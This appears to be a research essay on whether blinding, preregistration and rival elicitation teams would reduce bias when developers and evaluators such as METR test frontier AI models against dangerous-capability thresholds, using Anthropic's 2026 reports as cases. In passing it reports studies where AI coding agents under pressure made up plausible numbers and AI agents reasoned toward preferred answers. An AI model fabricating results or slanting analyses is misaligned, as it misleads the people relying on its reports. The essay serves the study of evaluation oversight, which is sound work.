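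How much Anthropic tests a model depends partly on what it expects to find. It may omit slow methods, such as uplift trials, for a model that does not advance the frontier, because they are unlikely to change the assessment. If the safeguards for a threshold are already in place, it may also spend less time discussing whether the model has crossed it. Both are sensible ways to save effort, but they risk giving the least scrutiny to a model that everyone wrongly believes is ordinary.

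Anthropic runs most of the tests itself, but outsiders helped write several of them. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two companies, Deloitte and Signature Science, helped develop the long virology tasks. Outside evaluators also test versions of the model with and without training to refuse harmful requests, and their findings contribute to the decision to launch.

### Marks, and what happens when a model reaches them

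For each automated test, Anthropic publishes a "benchmark of notable capability", such as the 0.80 for the long virology tasks. The RNA design test has two benchmarks. A model meets the lower one if its average score beats the 75th percentile of the 57 people who have taken the test, and the higher one if it beats the best of them. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower benchmark both for designing sequences and for predicting how well existing ones work. Neither benchmark is a capability threshold, because a high score on this test cannot establish that a model has reached CB-2.

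For this test, Anthropic's earlier system cards reported the accuracy of the model's predictions over all sequences and the score of its single best design. Anthropic later found that two other measures, accuracy on the top 5% of sequences and the median score of all the designs, distinguished recent models more clearly. It now reports these too, but still applies the marks to the original measures for consistency with the earlier cards. Preregistration has much the same aim, which is to let evaluators learn from a new measure while still applying the mark to the one they chose before seeing the results.

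A change to the virology questions with images had a larger effect. Anthropic updated the test to support the reasoning settings of newer models, and gives the scores of two earlier models on both versions:

| | Old version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The update reversed the order of the two models. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful for CB-1, and all four scores are far above the 0.221 mark. But if the mark had been 0.57, each model would have passed on one version and failed on the other. Whoever chose the version would have decided the result, so the choice has to come before anyone has run both versions.

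In one of Anthropic's evaluations, a model runs an influence campaign on its own. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the people the model was trying to influence were simulated.

These are good reasons for doubt, but the second was known before the run and would weaken a reassuring score as much as an alarming one. A rule recorded in advance could have stated what would follow a score in that range, such as a trial with human participants. Without such a rule, evaluators decide how much to trust a test after they know its result, when a preference for one answer can most easily affect their decision.

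The finding on novel weapons left more room for judgement. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 partly because it had not significantly improved on weaknesses that had already kept Mythos 5 below that threshold. It adds that better prompts and scaffolds partly remedy these weaknesses, although gaps in ideas and knowledge remain even with persistent effort. The finding therefore depends partly on how hard the elicitors tried, even though no score decided it.

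Mowshowitz sees a danger in a series of model improvements that each look too small to matter. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and he is not convinced that Anthropic's method would catch that in advance. Blinding would do little about this. A fixed description of what a model at the threshold can do would help more, because evaluators could compare every new model with it instead of with the previous model.

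### The thresholds revised in 2026

Anthropic has also changed what follows from crossing a threshold. Under its previous policy, it committed to safeguards that would limit the absolute risk from its own models. The third version of the policy has a table that lists, for each capability threshold, the safeguards Anthropic believes are needed across the industry and those it plans to adopt itself. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on what every developer does.

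This might slightly reduce the pressure on evaluators, because a finding no longer leads as directly to a company commitment. But some pressure remains. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities and therefore still applied its CB-1 safeguards.

The August risk report covers changes to the thresholds, including the change from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute" in the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic says a model crosses CB-2 under the new wording if a well-resourced team could use it to carry out the whole process, from designing an agent to deploying it, without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

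The new wording is harder to meet, since a model can be a great help to a specialist without replacing one. It is also somewhat easier to test, because evaluators can compare teams that include a specialist with teams that have only the model, which is roughly what the tabletop exercise did. They still have to decide how close the two groups' results must be before the model counts as a substitute.

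The threshold for automated AI research is crossed if models could replace Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress, which in practice means a sustained doubling of the pace.

The acceleration condition is less definite than the figure of two makes it look. Evaluators need to know how many months count as "sustained", and how to separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff or computing power. They also need a baseline. Anthropic uses an index of general capability, adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI, on which Mythos 5.1 scored about 162 (95% confidence interval 158 to 169). That score is above the long-run trend but roughly on the trend since Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic took this to mean that progress had not accelerated further. Someone using the long-run trend as the baseline could read the same score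 as a sign of acceleration.

Anthropic says it used the same method as in three earlier system cards, which leaves it less freedom to choose a convenient baseline for a particular model. It also relies on internal measures of research speed, many of which it has redacted from the public risk report.

### A result just below two

The public and private versions of the August risk report show how much can depend on the wording of a close result. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version acknowledged that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered an overall speed-up above 2 plausible.

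METR used one of the leading indicators in the private report to calculate that research was going 1.97 times as fast. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An increase of about 1.5% in that indicator would have brought the calculated speedup to 2.

Suppose the estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3 and its errors follow a normal distribution. The chance that the true figure is above 2 would be

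P(true value > 2) = 1 − Φ((2 − 1.97)/0.3) = 1 − Φ(0.1) ≈ 46%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower this chance, but hardly to a level that anyone would ignore. A reader who saw only "less than two" would not know that the question was nearly even.

The decision rule therefore matters more than the estimate. If the threshold counts as crossed only when the central estimate reaches 2, the models were below it. METR's 2024 protocol instead puts the burden of proof on the developer. An estimate of 1.97 would meet its 95% standard only if the standard error were smaller than 0.03/1.645, or about 0.018, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely.

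METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger is high. A developer should report the two findings separately, since otherwise confidence that the risk is low can make it easier to decide that the threshold has not been crossed.

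Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from research automation by Claude Opus 4.6 or less capable models was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Both disagreements were about interpretation, so hiding scores from elicitors would not have resolved either. But Anthropic could have recorded in advance how it would treat an estimate of 1.97.

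### The terms of METR's assessments

METR has assessed Anthropic's models under several arrangements in 2026. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's capabilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not establish a limit. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, tests and information for a more confident assessment.

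By September, more of the evidence came from the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's benchmark scores, its answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one of its staff and METR's own knowledge of earlier models. METR supplemented these with its own tests, including an open-ended research task and a constrained version of a public competition in AI research. METR had access to the model for 10 business days, half of what the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

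Later that month, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on similar terms and said it had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. That matters when Anthropic describes METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 as consistent with its own assessment, because two assessments can easily agree if one relies largely on evidence supplied by the other party.

METR published its assessment of Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but the observations in it date from 23 September. Between those dates, METR finished a broader study of research at Anthropic, using much more internal information, and it referred readers to that study for its fuller view. The study refers to the snapshot METR had tested as "Model 3 Early".

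METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive data from inside the company.

| Subject | What METR received | Anthropic's control over the text |
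|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June | API access (remote use of the model) and a small amount of information | Not stated |
| Mythos 5.1, September | API access for 10 business days, benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit before METR signed off |
| Opus 5.5, September | API access for 10 business days | Could review and edit before METR signed off |
| Misalignment section of the risk report, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto publication or redact any part |
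| Acceleration of AI research, November | The private risk report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information |
| Mythos 5.2, November | API access and some information | Could review and edit before METR signed off |

METR assessed Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, so Anthropic could not reward a favourable finding with a fee. METR wrote the first draft of each summary and approved the final text, so Anthropic could not publish wording that METR rejected. Readers cannot see what changed between the draft and the final text.

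Such changes may be harmless. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing from their review, and that its comments led to only minor changes and none to their conclusions. A short statement like this helps readers judge how editing rights affected a text. METR could go further by publishing a hash of its first draft before sending the draft to Anthropic. If Anthropic later agreed to release the draft, anyone could check it against the hash.

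The November study shows the limits of such disclosure. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose the existence of the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement about what it meant.

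### Evaluators with the access of employees

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to its own employees' access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations. It had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

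Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company. This removes one financial reason to prefer a low score but does not limit what the evaluators know. Deep access makes them much harder to blind, because someone who works like an employee will see internal results and hear what colleagues think of a new model long before the final test.

That is acceptable for an interpreter, who needs to understand how the developer reached its conclusion. It is a problem for an outside elicitor, who could tune harder or stop sooner after hearing that a model was close to a threshold. An organisation with such access could have one group study the developer's evidence and another elicit the model's capabilities without seeing the first group's files. The second group would still need to know how the developer trained the model and which tools the model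 can use.

Deep access lets evaluators check whether the developer followed its own rules, which outsiders cannot do from a system card. An embedded team could look at the dates on the decision rule, the frozen configuration and the final run, and see whether anyone ran the held-out tasks twice. It could then report whether these steps happened in the right order without publishing confidential details about the model.

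### What official guidance asks for

The International Network recommends preregistration as best practice, including a draft report of the results that is approved before the evaluators receive the model. To write this draft, the evaluators have to choose which scores will appear in the main table. They can also write one conclusion for a score above the threshold and another for a score below it. When the results arrive, they fill in the numbers and explain any departure from the draft.

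The Network gives this advice only in its glossary. The main text guides evaluators through their work step by step, but it has no step for preregistration and leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, so an evaluator could follow every step and still decide what a score means after seeing it.

Evaluators' expectations can also affect the result at some of these steps. The Network tells evaluators to begin with small runs and confirm that the results are broadly in the expected range before starting a full one. This catches bugs early, but an evaluator who expects a weak model may accept a low score caused by a broken tool, which one who expects a strong model would investigate. If evaluators write down the expected range and their reasons for it beforehand, a reviewer can at least see which results they would have questioned.

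The guidance allows evaluators to refine a marking scheme after seeing early answers, because open-ended questions can produce good responses that nobody anticipated. They must record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results, and they must make the changes on a tuning set kept separate from the data for the final score. A preregistered plan can therefore let evaluators improve the marking scheme on the tuning set, then freeze it, along with the prompts and tools, before the final run.

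Much of this builds on NIST AI 800-2, US guidance on evaluation that the Network cites as an initial public draft. The Network follows it in distinguishing how a model produces its answers from how evaluators mark them. It says evaluators should always mark every model the same way, but may vary prompts and settings if they want to find out what each model can do at its best, since a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

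This distinction is useful for blinding because elicitors need to be free to change the prompts and settings and see the effects, but they don't have the same need to change how the held-out tasks are marked. A custodian can therefore fix the marking from the start.

European rules set a standard for evaluations without prescribing all of these steps. The Network notes that an appendix to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means, roughly, that a score reflects the model's ability and not some other influence on the test. External validity means that the result holds outside the test, and reproducibility means that others can obtain it again.

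Blinding supports internal validity because it makes an evaluator's preference a less likely explanation for the score. It does not improve external validity. A reproducible score can still be biased. If an elicitor stopped tuning too soon, anyone who reran the same configuration would get the same low result.

Guidance on separating duties comes mainly from industry. A developer could combine the separate teams that the Frontier Model Forum describes with the Network's advice. Before testing begins, the assessment team would write the draft report and the decision-makers would approve its decision rule. The developer would then need to seal only the final scores.

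The Network accepts that outside evaluators may not have the resources to follow every practice, and doesn't specify which ones they should prioritize. Preregistration is among the practices that add the least work, since someone has to write the report anyway.

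## Would blinding improve decisions enough to justify its costs?

Preregistration adds little work, but sealing scores takes staff, tasks and time that a developer could spend on elicitation. Whether sealing them is worthwhile depends first on how much evaluators' hopes and expectations change their results today. There is little direct evidence on this, and no published experiment seems to have randomly assigned evaluators of frontier models to see or not see their scores and then compared the findings.

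The closest evidence comes from AI agents that analyse data. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents identical numbers under different descriptions. In one task, the agents used 20,000 synthetic health records to decide whether an exposure caused a type of throat cancer. Yang labelled the exposure alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "X". The data contained a real harmful effect, but an agent could hide it by adjusting for the wrong variables. The other tasks concerned election fraud and the outcome of a military attack.

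Across 1,800 runs, the agents were most likely to answer yes when the description matched their prior beliefs and least likely when it contradicted them. Some also ran more analyses or chose different methods depending on the description, most clearly in the medical task. When Yang gave the agents less discretion in that task, the differences shrank but did not disappear.

AI models already grade answers and search transcripts for faults, and they might judge the same transcript differently if they knew which model had produced it. But Yang varied only the expectations of AI agents, so the study did not test people or the effect of wanting a particular result.

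*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a test in which prompts pushed two coding agents to confirm published findings. Under this pressure, Claude Code's accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.1%, and Codex's rose from 62.1% to 74.1%. But when the agents had previously reported, correctly, that they could not complete an analysis, the new prompts led them to make up plausible numbers.

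Developers could run a similar test on any agent they use for elicitation by telling half the copies that the threshold is 60% and the other half that it is 80%, then comparing their scores. A test on human elicitors would cost more, because each would need to tune separately, but it would measure the bias that blinding is supposed to remove.

### Conflicting evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have measured the effect of blinding in two main ways. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome. For each trial they calculated

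ratio of odds ratios = (odds ratio from unblinded assessors) / (odds ratio from blinded assessors)

An odds ratio compares the odds of a bad outcome, such as an unhealed wound, with and without the treatment. A ratio of odds ratios below 1 means the unblinded assessors saw more benefit than the blinded ones. The average ratio of odds ratios was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96. At that average, a treatment that truly cut the odds of failure by 20% would appear to unblinded assessors to cut them by about 49%.

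A few changed judgements were enough to produce this bias. Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of assessments in the median trial, and reclassifying about 3% of patients would typically have removed the bias. The design is strong because both groups judged largely the same patients. But most of the trials concerned surgery or other procedures, most of the outcomes were subjective, and none was clearly objective, such as death.

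*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as MetaBLIND, found a different result. It compared blinded and unblinded trials within each of 142 meta-analyses, which pool several trials of the same question. Together they covered 1,153 trials. For assessors of subjective outcomes, the average ratio was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18). Bias was not clearly greater for more subjective outcomes.

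MetaBLIND is much larger, but it compares different trials, which may differ in ways other than blinding. For instance, trials with blinded assessors tended to have better safeguards when assigning patients to groups. Adjusting for this and other factors one at a time made little difference, but unmeasured factors could still have hidden an effect. The interval also includes a 14% exaggeration. Moustgaard and colleagues concluded that blinding might matter less than people believe, but recommended keeping it until someone had repeated the study.

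Later reviews suggest that the bias is real but smaller. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined 47 studies, including MetaBLIND. The average ratio for unblinded assessors was 0.86 in comparisons within trials and 0.82 in comparisons between trials. Pitre and colleagues suggest that researchers may be more likely to use blinding where they expect bias, which would make blinded and unblinded trials look more alike. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) also concludes that trials exaggerate effects if they do not blind patients and assessors. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* reports that one meta-analysis of animal research found effects about 40% larger when assessors were unblinded.

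These figures mostly concern people who judge outcomes. Elicitors are more like the doctors in a trial, because they affect how well a model performs much as doctors affect how well patients do. Interpreters are more like the statisticians, who decide how to analyse the results.

| Unblinded person in a trial | Nearest role in AI testing | Moustgaard and colleagues | Pitre and colleagues, between trials |
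|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessor | Scorer | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Healthcare provider | Elicitor | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) | 0.92 (0.79 to 1.07) |
| Statistician | Interpreter | Not studied | One study with data, which was very uncertain |

The case for blinding scorers therefore has better support than the case for blinding elicitors or interpreters.

Studies of side effects are a closer parallel to tests for dangerous capabilities, because in both the sponsor would prefer to find nothing. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reports a ratio of 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.88) for trials that did not blind participants, which suggests that these trials understated harm. Sponsors' interests may also affect conclusions. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, guidance on planning trials, cites a review in which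 industry-funded studies were 1.34 times as likely as others to reach favourable conclusions. Neither figure measures how a developer's staff behave when they test their own model, and blinding would not remove every effect of funding.

### What carries over to automatic grading

Scoring a multiple-choice test against an answer key is like counting deaths in a trial, because the scorer has almost nothing to decide. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found that blinding assessors had a negligible average effect (a ratio of 1.01) in studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes, but that studies of subjective outcomes alone showed clear exaggeration when assessors were not blinded.

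Even when grading is automatic, people write the grading rules and decide which failed attempts to repair. Suppose that unblinded reviewers change 3% of results, as in the median medical trial. On a test with 136 held-out tasks, that is about four tasks. If the finding depends only on whether the model reaches a 70% threshold, which means passing at least 96 tasks, reviewers who want a low score will change the finding whenever the correct score is between 96 and 99.

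| Model's true pass rate | Chance that losing four passes changes the finding |
|---|---|
| 60% | Less than 1% |
| 70% | About 27% |
| 80% | About 2% |

The 3% figure comes from medicine and could be far too high or too low for AI tests. But a bias of this size would rarely affect the decision unless the model was close to the threshold.

Elicitation leaves much more room for bias. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a 2024 case in which GPT-4 Turbo first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type in a hacking test. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. Nothing suggests that the first testers wanted a low score. But an evaluator who wanted one could get it by not building the better scaffold, and blinded graders would mark every answer correctly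 without noticing the omission.

### The costs

Holding tasks out for the final score leaves fewer for tuning. In the earlier example of two configurations 10 points apart, elicitors with 75 development tasks chose the better one about 95% of the time, compared with 82% for those with 25. Since a wrong choice loses 10 points, the average loss is about 0.5 points with 75 tasks and 1.8 with 25. Moving 50 tasks to the held-out set therefore lowers the final score by about 1.3 points on average.

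That can be more than blinding gains. Let *q* be the share of evaluations in which elicitors would stop early because they like the score, *b* the number of points this costs, and *r* the share of the problem that sealing prevents. Sealing raises the average score if

*q* × *b* × *r* > *e*

where *e* is the number of points lost through weaker elicitation. If a quarter of evaluations would lose 6 points, and sealing prevents half of that because elicitors can often guess the score, the gain is only 0.75 points. If half of evaluations have the problem, the gain is 1.5 points. Nobody knows the real values, so a developer cannot assume that blinding makes scores more accurate.

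But most of the 1.3 points comes from holding tasks out, which evaluators need to do anyway to avoid reporting a lucky result. For a team that already does this, *e* includes only what sealing adds. For example, elicitors may stop too soon because they do not know the result is close, or miss a fault that a surprisingly low score would have revealed.

Staff time depends on how much of the final run people read. If two reviewers each read 300 transcripts at 20 minutes per transcript, they need 200 hours in total, or five working weeks for one person. A careful team would do some of this reading anyway, so blinding mainly adds the second reviewer's time, the removal of names and scores, and the custodian's work. Pitre and colleagues note that blinding also takes significant resources in medical trials and makes them harder to run.

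Delaying a public release by a week costs the developer money but exposes nobody to the model. Delay is riskier during internal use, though emergency disclosure and an unblinded safety officer reduce the danger, as long as someone reads the results as they arrive. A long delay could also do indirect harm, because a developer with a fixed launch date might compensate by allowing less time for elicitation.

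### Missing a danger or raising a false alarm

Tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it lacks one. Barnett and Thiergart describe evaluations as setting a lower bound on ability. A model that legitimately completes a task can do at least that much, but one that fails might have succeeded with better tools or further training. Missing a danger can also lead to irreversible harm, whereas the developer can lift unnecessary safeguards later.

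False alarms still have costs. Filters can block legitimate research in biology or computer security, and repeated alarms may lead people to ignore the tests. Suppose that missing a dangerous ability would be *L* times as bad as applying the safeguards unnecessarily. If the chance that the model has the ability is *p*, the safeguards are worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/(1 + *L*)

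If both mistakes are equally bad, the developer should apply the safeguards when *p* is above 50%. If missing the danger is nine times as bad, the cutoff falls to 10%.

This asymmetry is a reason not to hide transcripts or development scores from elicitors, because hiding them makes them more likely to miss an ability. It supports blinding scorers and the people who review faults, since they can do their work without the total. It also supports sealing held-out scores from anyone who might stop the search because the result is convenient, provided the stopping rule requires enough work.

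Evaluators whose job is to find dangers can be blinded less strictly than others. If a safety team suspects that a model is stronger than its score, it can keep searching with full information, then confirm any high result on fresh held-out tasks to guard against a lucky result. Blinding everyone equally would give up this longer search, which makes the team less likely to miss a dangerous ability.

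### Cheaper ways to reduce the same bias

Official guidance already recommends ordinary preregistration, which fixes the analysis in advance. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a stricter version for research that uses language models. The researcher fixes the whole configuration and then runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so nobody can have tuned it on that model.

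They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In one, models had to say whether AI wrote peer reviews from 2020, although people presumably wrote all of them. When one of 11 configurations produced a false result on one model, it did not on the next model in about 74% of cases. The figure for the other question, about calories in food diaries, was 73%. In a preregistered test on a new model, six of seven misleading configurations no longer produced false results.

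A developer could not test for dangerous capabilities using only a configuration built for an older model, because it may not draw out enough of what a new model can do. But the developer could run that configuration first and record the score as a floor. If the tuned configuration then scored clearly lower on the same held-out tasks, the elicitors would have to explain why. This check takes one extra run and catches some cases of weak elicitation that sealing alone would miss.

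Rewarding a second elicitation team for beating the first would address early stopping more directly. The first team would know that a rival will expose careless work, and the second would have a reason to keep looking. The hacking example shows how much a fresh attempt can add, although it wasn't a contest.

The reward has to depend on new held-out tasks, or the second team could win by trying many configurations and reporting the luckiest. Even then, the reward has to require a minimum lead. If two equally good configurations get different results on 30% of 136 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(0.30/136), or about 4.7 percentage points. The second team would then need a lead of about 7.7 points to keep its chance of winning by luck at 5%. Evaluators would also have to reject passes that came from cheating. The main drawback is the work of a second round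 of elicitation, but unlike a custodian's work, it may find abilities that the first team missed.

Published logs of every configuration help readers judge whether evaluators stopped early or searched excessively. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) explains how quickly the options multiply. Five prompts, three scaffolds, three budgets, two retry rules and two grading rules make 180 possible configurations. The best score from 180 configurations means something different from a score from the only configuration tried.

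Elicitors have to set up these logs deliberately. Ashton (2026), in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, warns that analysis by prompting an AI leaves no audit trail by default, and that each new attempt can feel like a refinement when it is another chance to get a preferred answer. Ashton also argues that advance commitments are not enough without hostile review and mechanical checks. A full log from a biological weapons test could teach others how to draw out the dangerous ability, so it might have to go to an outside reviewer instead of being published.

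If an AI agent does the tuning, evaluators can also repeat its search, which they couldn't do with a human elicitor's month of work. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes rerunning an agent and its analysis on parts of the data to estimate how often it chooses an analysis because the result looks favourable, then correcting the reported statistics. The method was designed for empirical research, so evaluators would have to adapt it.

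Developers can also explain why they think their elicitation was good enough. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulation should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them to outside experts. If a developer cannot justify an important assumption, it should not use the test to argue that the model is safe. This requirement would expose weak elicitation even if nobody had wanted a low score.

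| Safeguard | Effect on stopping too early | Effect on searching for a high score | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed held-out scores | Reduces it, unless elicitors guess the score | Removes the inflation from choosing a lucky result | A custodian and some delay |
| Preregistration | Helps if it sets a minimum amount of work | Limits changes to the analysis | A few days of planning |
| Rival team | Strong | Can make it worse without fresh tasks | Up to twice the elicitation work |
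| Full logs | Lets reviewers see a short search | Lets reviewers see a long one | Record-keeping and confidential review |
| Treating doubtful models as over the threshold | Makes small errors matter less | None | Safeguards that some models do not need |

### When the exact score stops mattering

Anthropic's decision to treat Claude Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, despite its doubts, is an example of the last safeguard. Anthropic was already treating earlier models the same way, so it would almost certainly have applied the same safeguards if the virology score closest to the mark had been just below it instead of just above. Blinding the elicitors might have made that score more trustworthy without changing the decision.

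Precautionary safeguards can make an exact score unnecessary, but only while the developer is willing to keep them. If Anthropic wanted to argue that a later model was below CB-1 and did not need the safeguards, the size of any downward bias in the score would matter again. It also matters for CB-2, because Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of that threshold.

The rule also changes where bias matters. With a cutoff of 10%, bias that lowers an evaluator's estimate of the chance of danger from 30% to 20% changes nothing, but bias that lowers it from 12% to 8% removes the safeguards. The developer would need to set the cutoff before testing. Otherwise, staff could see the result and then decide how much doubt to tolerate.

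### Where blinding is worth it

A supporter of blinding can argue that honest people make small, convenient errors without noticing. In the trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues studied, blinded and unblinded assessors mostly agreed, but their few disagreements had a large effect. Sealing a score also protects an honest evaluator from the suspicion that they stopped at a convenient number.

The reply is that these trials mainly concern subjective assessments, while the largest changes in AI scores come from elicitation. Sealing the scores does not produce a better scaffold, and elicitors can often guess the result anyway. If a developer can afford only one of a custodian and a rival team, the team will often do more to find a hidden ability.

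Another objection is that blinding uses scarce staff and tasks to prevent motivated choices by AI evaluators, which nobody has measured. That could worsen weak elicitation, a known problem, and lead evaluators to underestimate capabilities, which is the more dangerous error. But the lack of a measurement doesn't show that the bias is small, and most of this burden disappears if elicitors keep full access to the development set. Blinding scorers is even less of a burden and has the best medical evidence behind it.

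The case for sealing scores is strongest when a model may be the first to cross a threshold, the result is likely to be close, and the developer would remove or avoid burdensome safeguards if the score were low. Sealing also requires enough similar tasks to tune on some and measure on others. Blinded grading is worthwhile whenever grading involves judgement, even if the elicitors can see everything.

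Sealing is not worth the effort when the safeguards will apply whatever the score, when the model is far from the threshold, or when only a dozen relevant tasks exist. It is also premature for a new test whose faults evaluators are still discovering. In those cases, further elicitation, a complete log and a cautious decision rule are likely to improve the decision more than sealing would.
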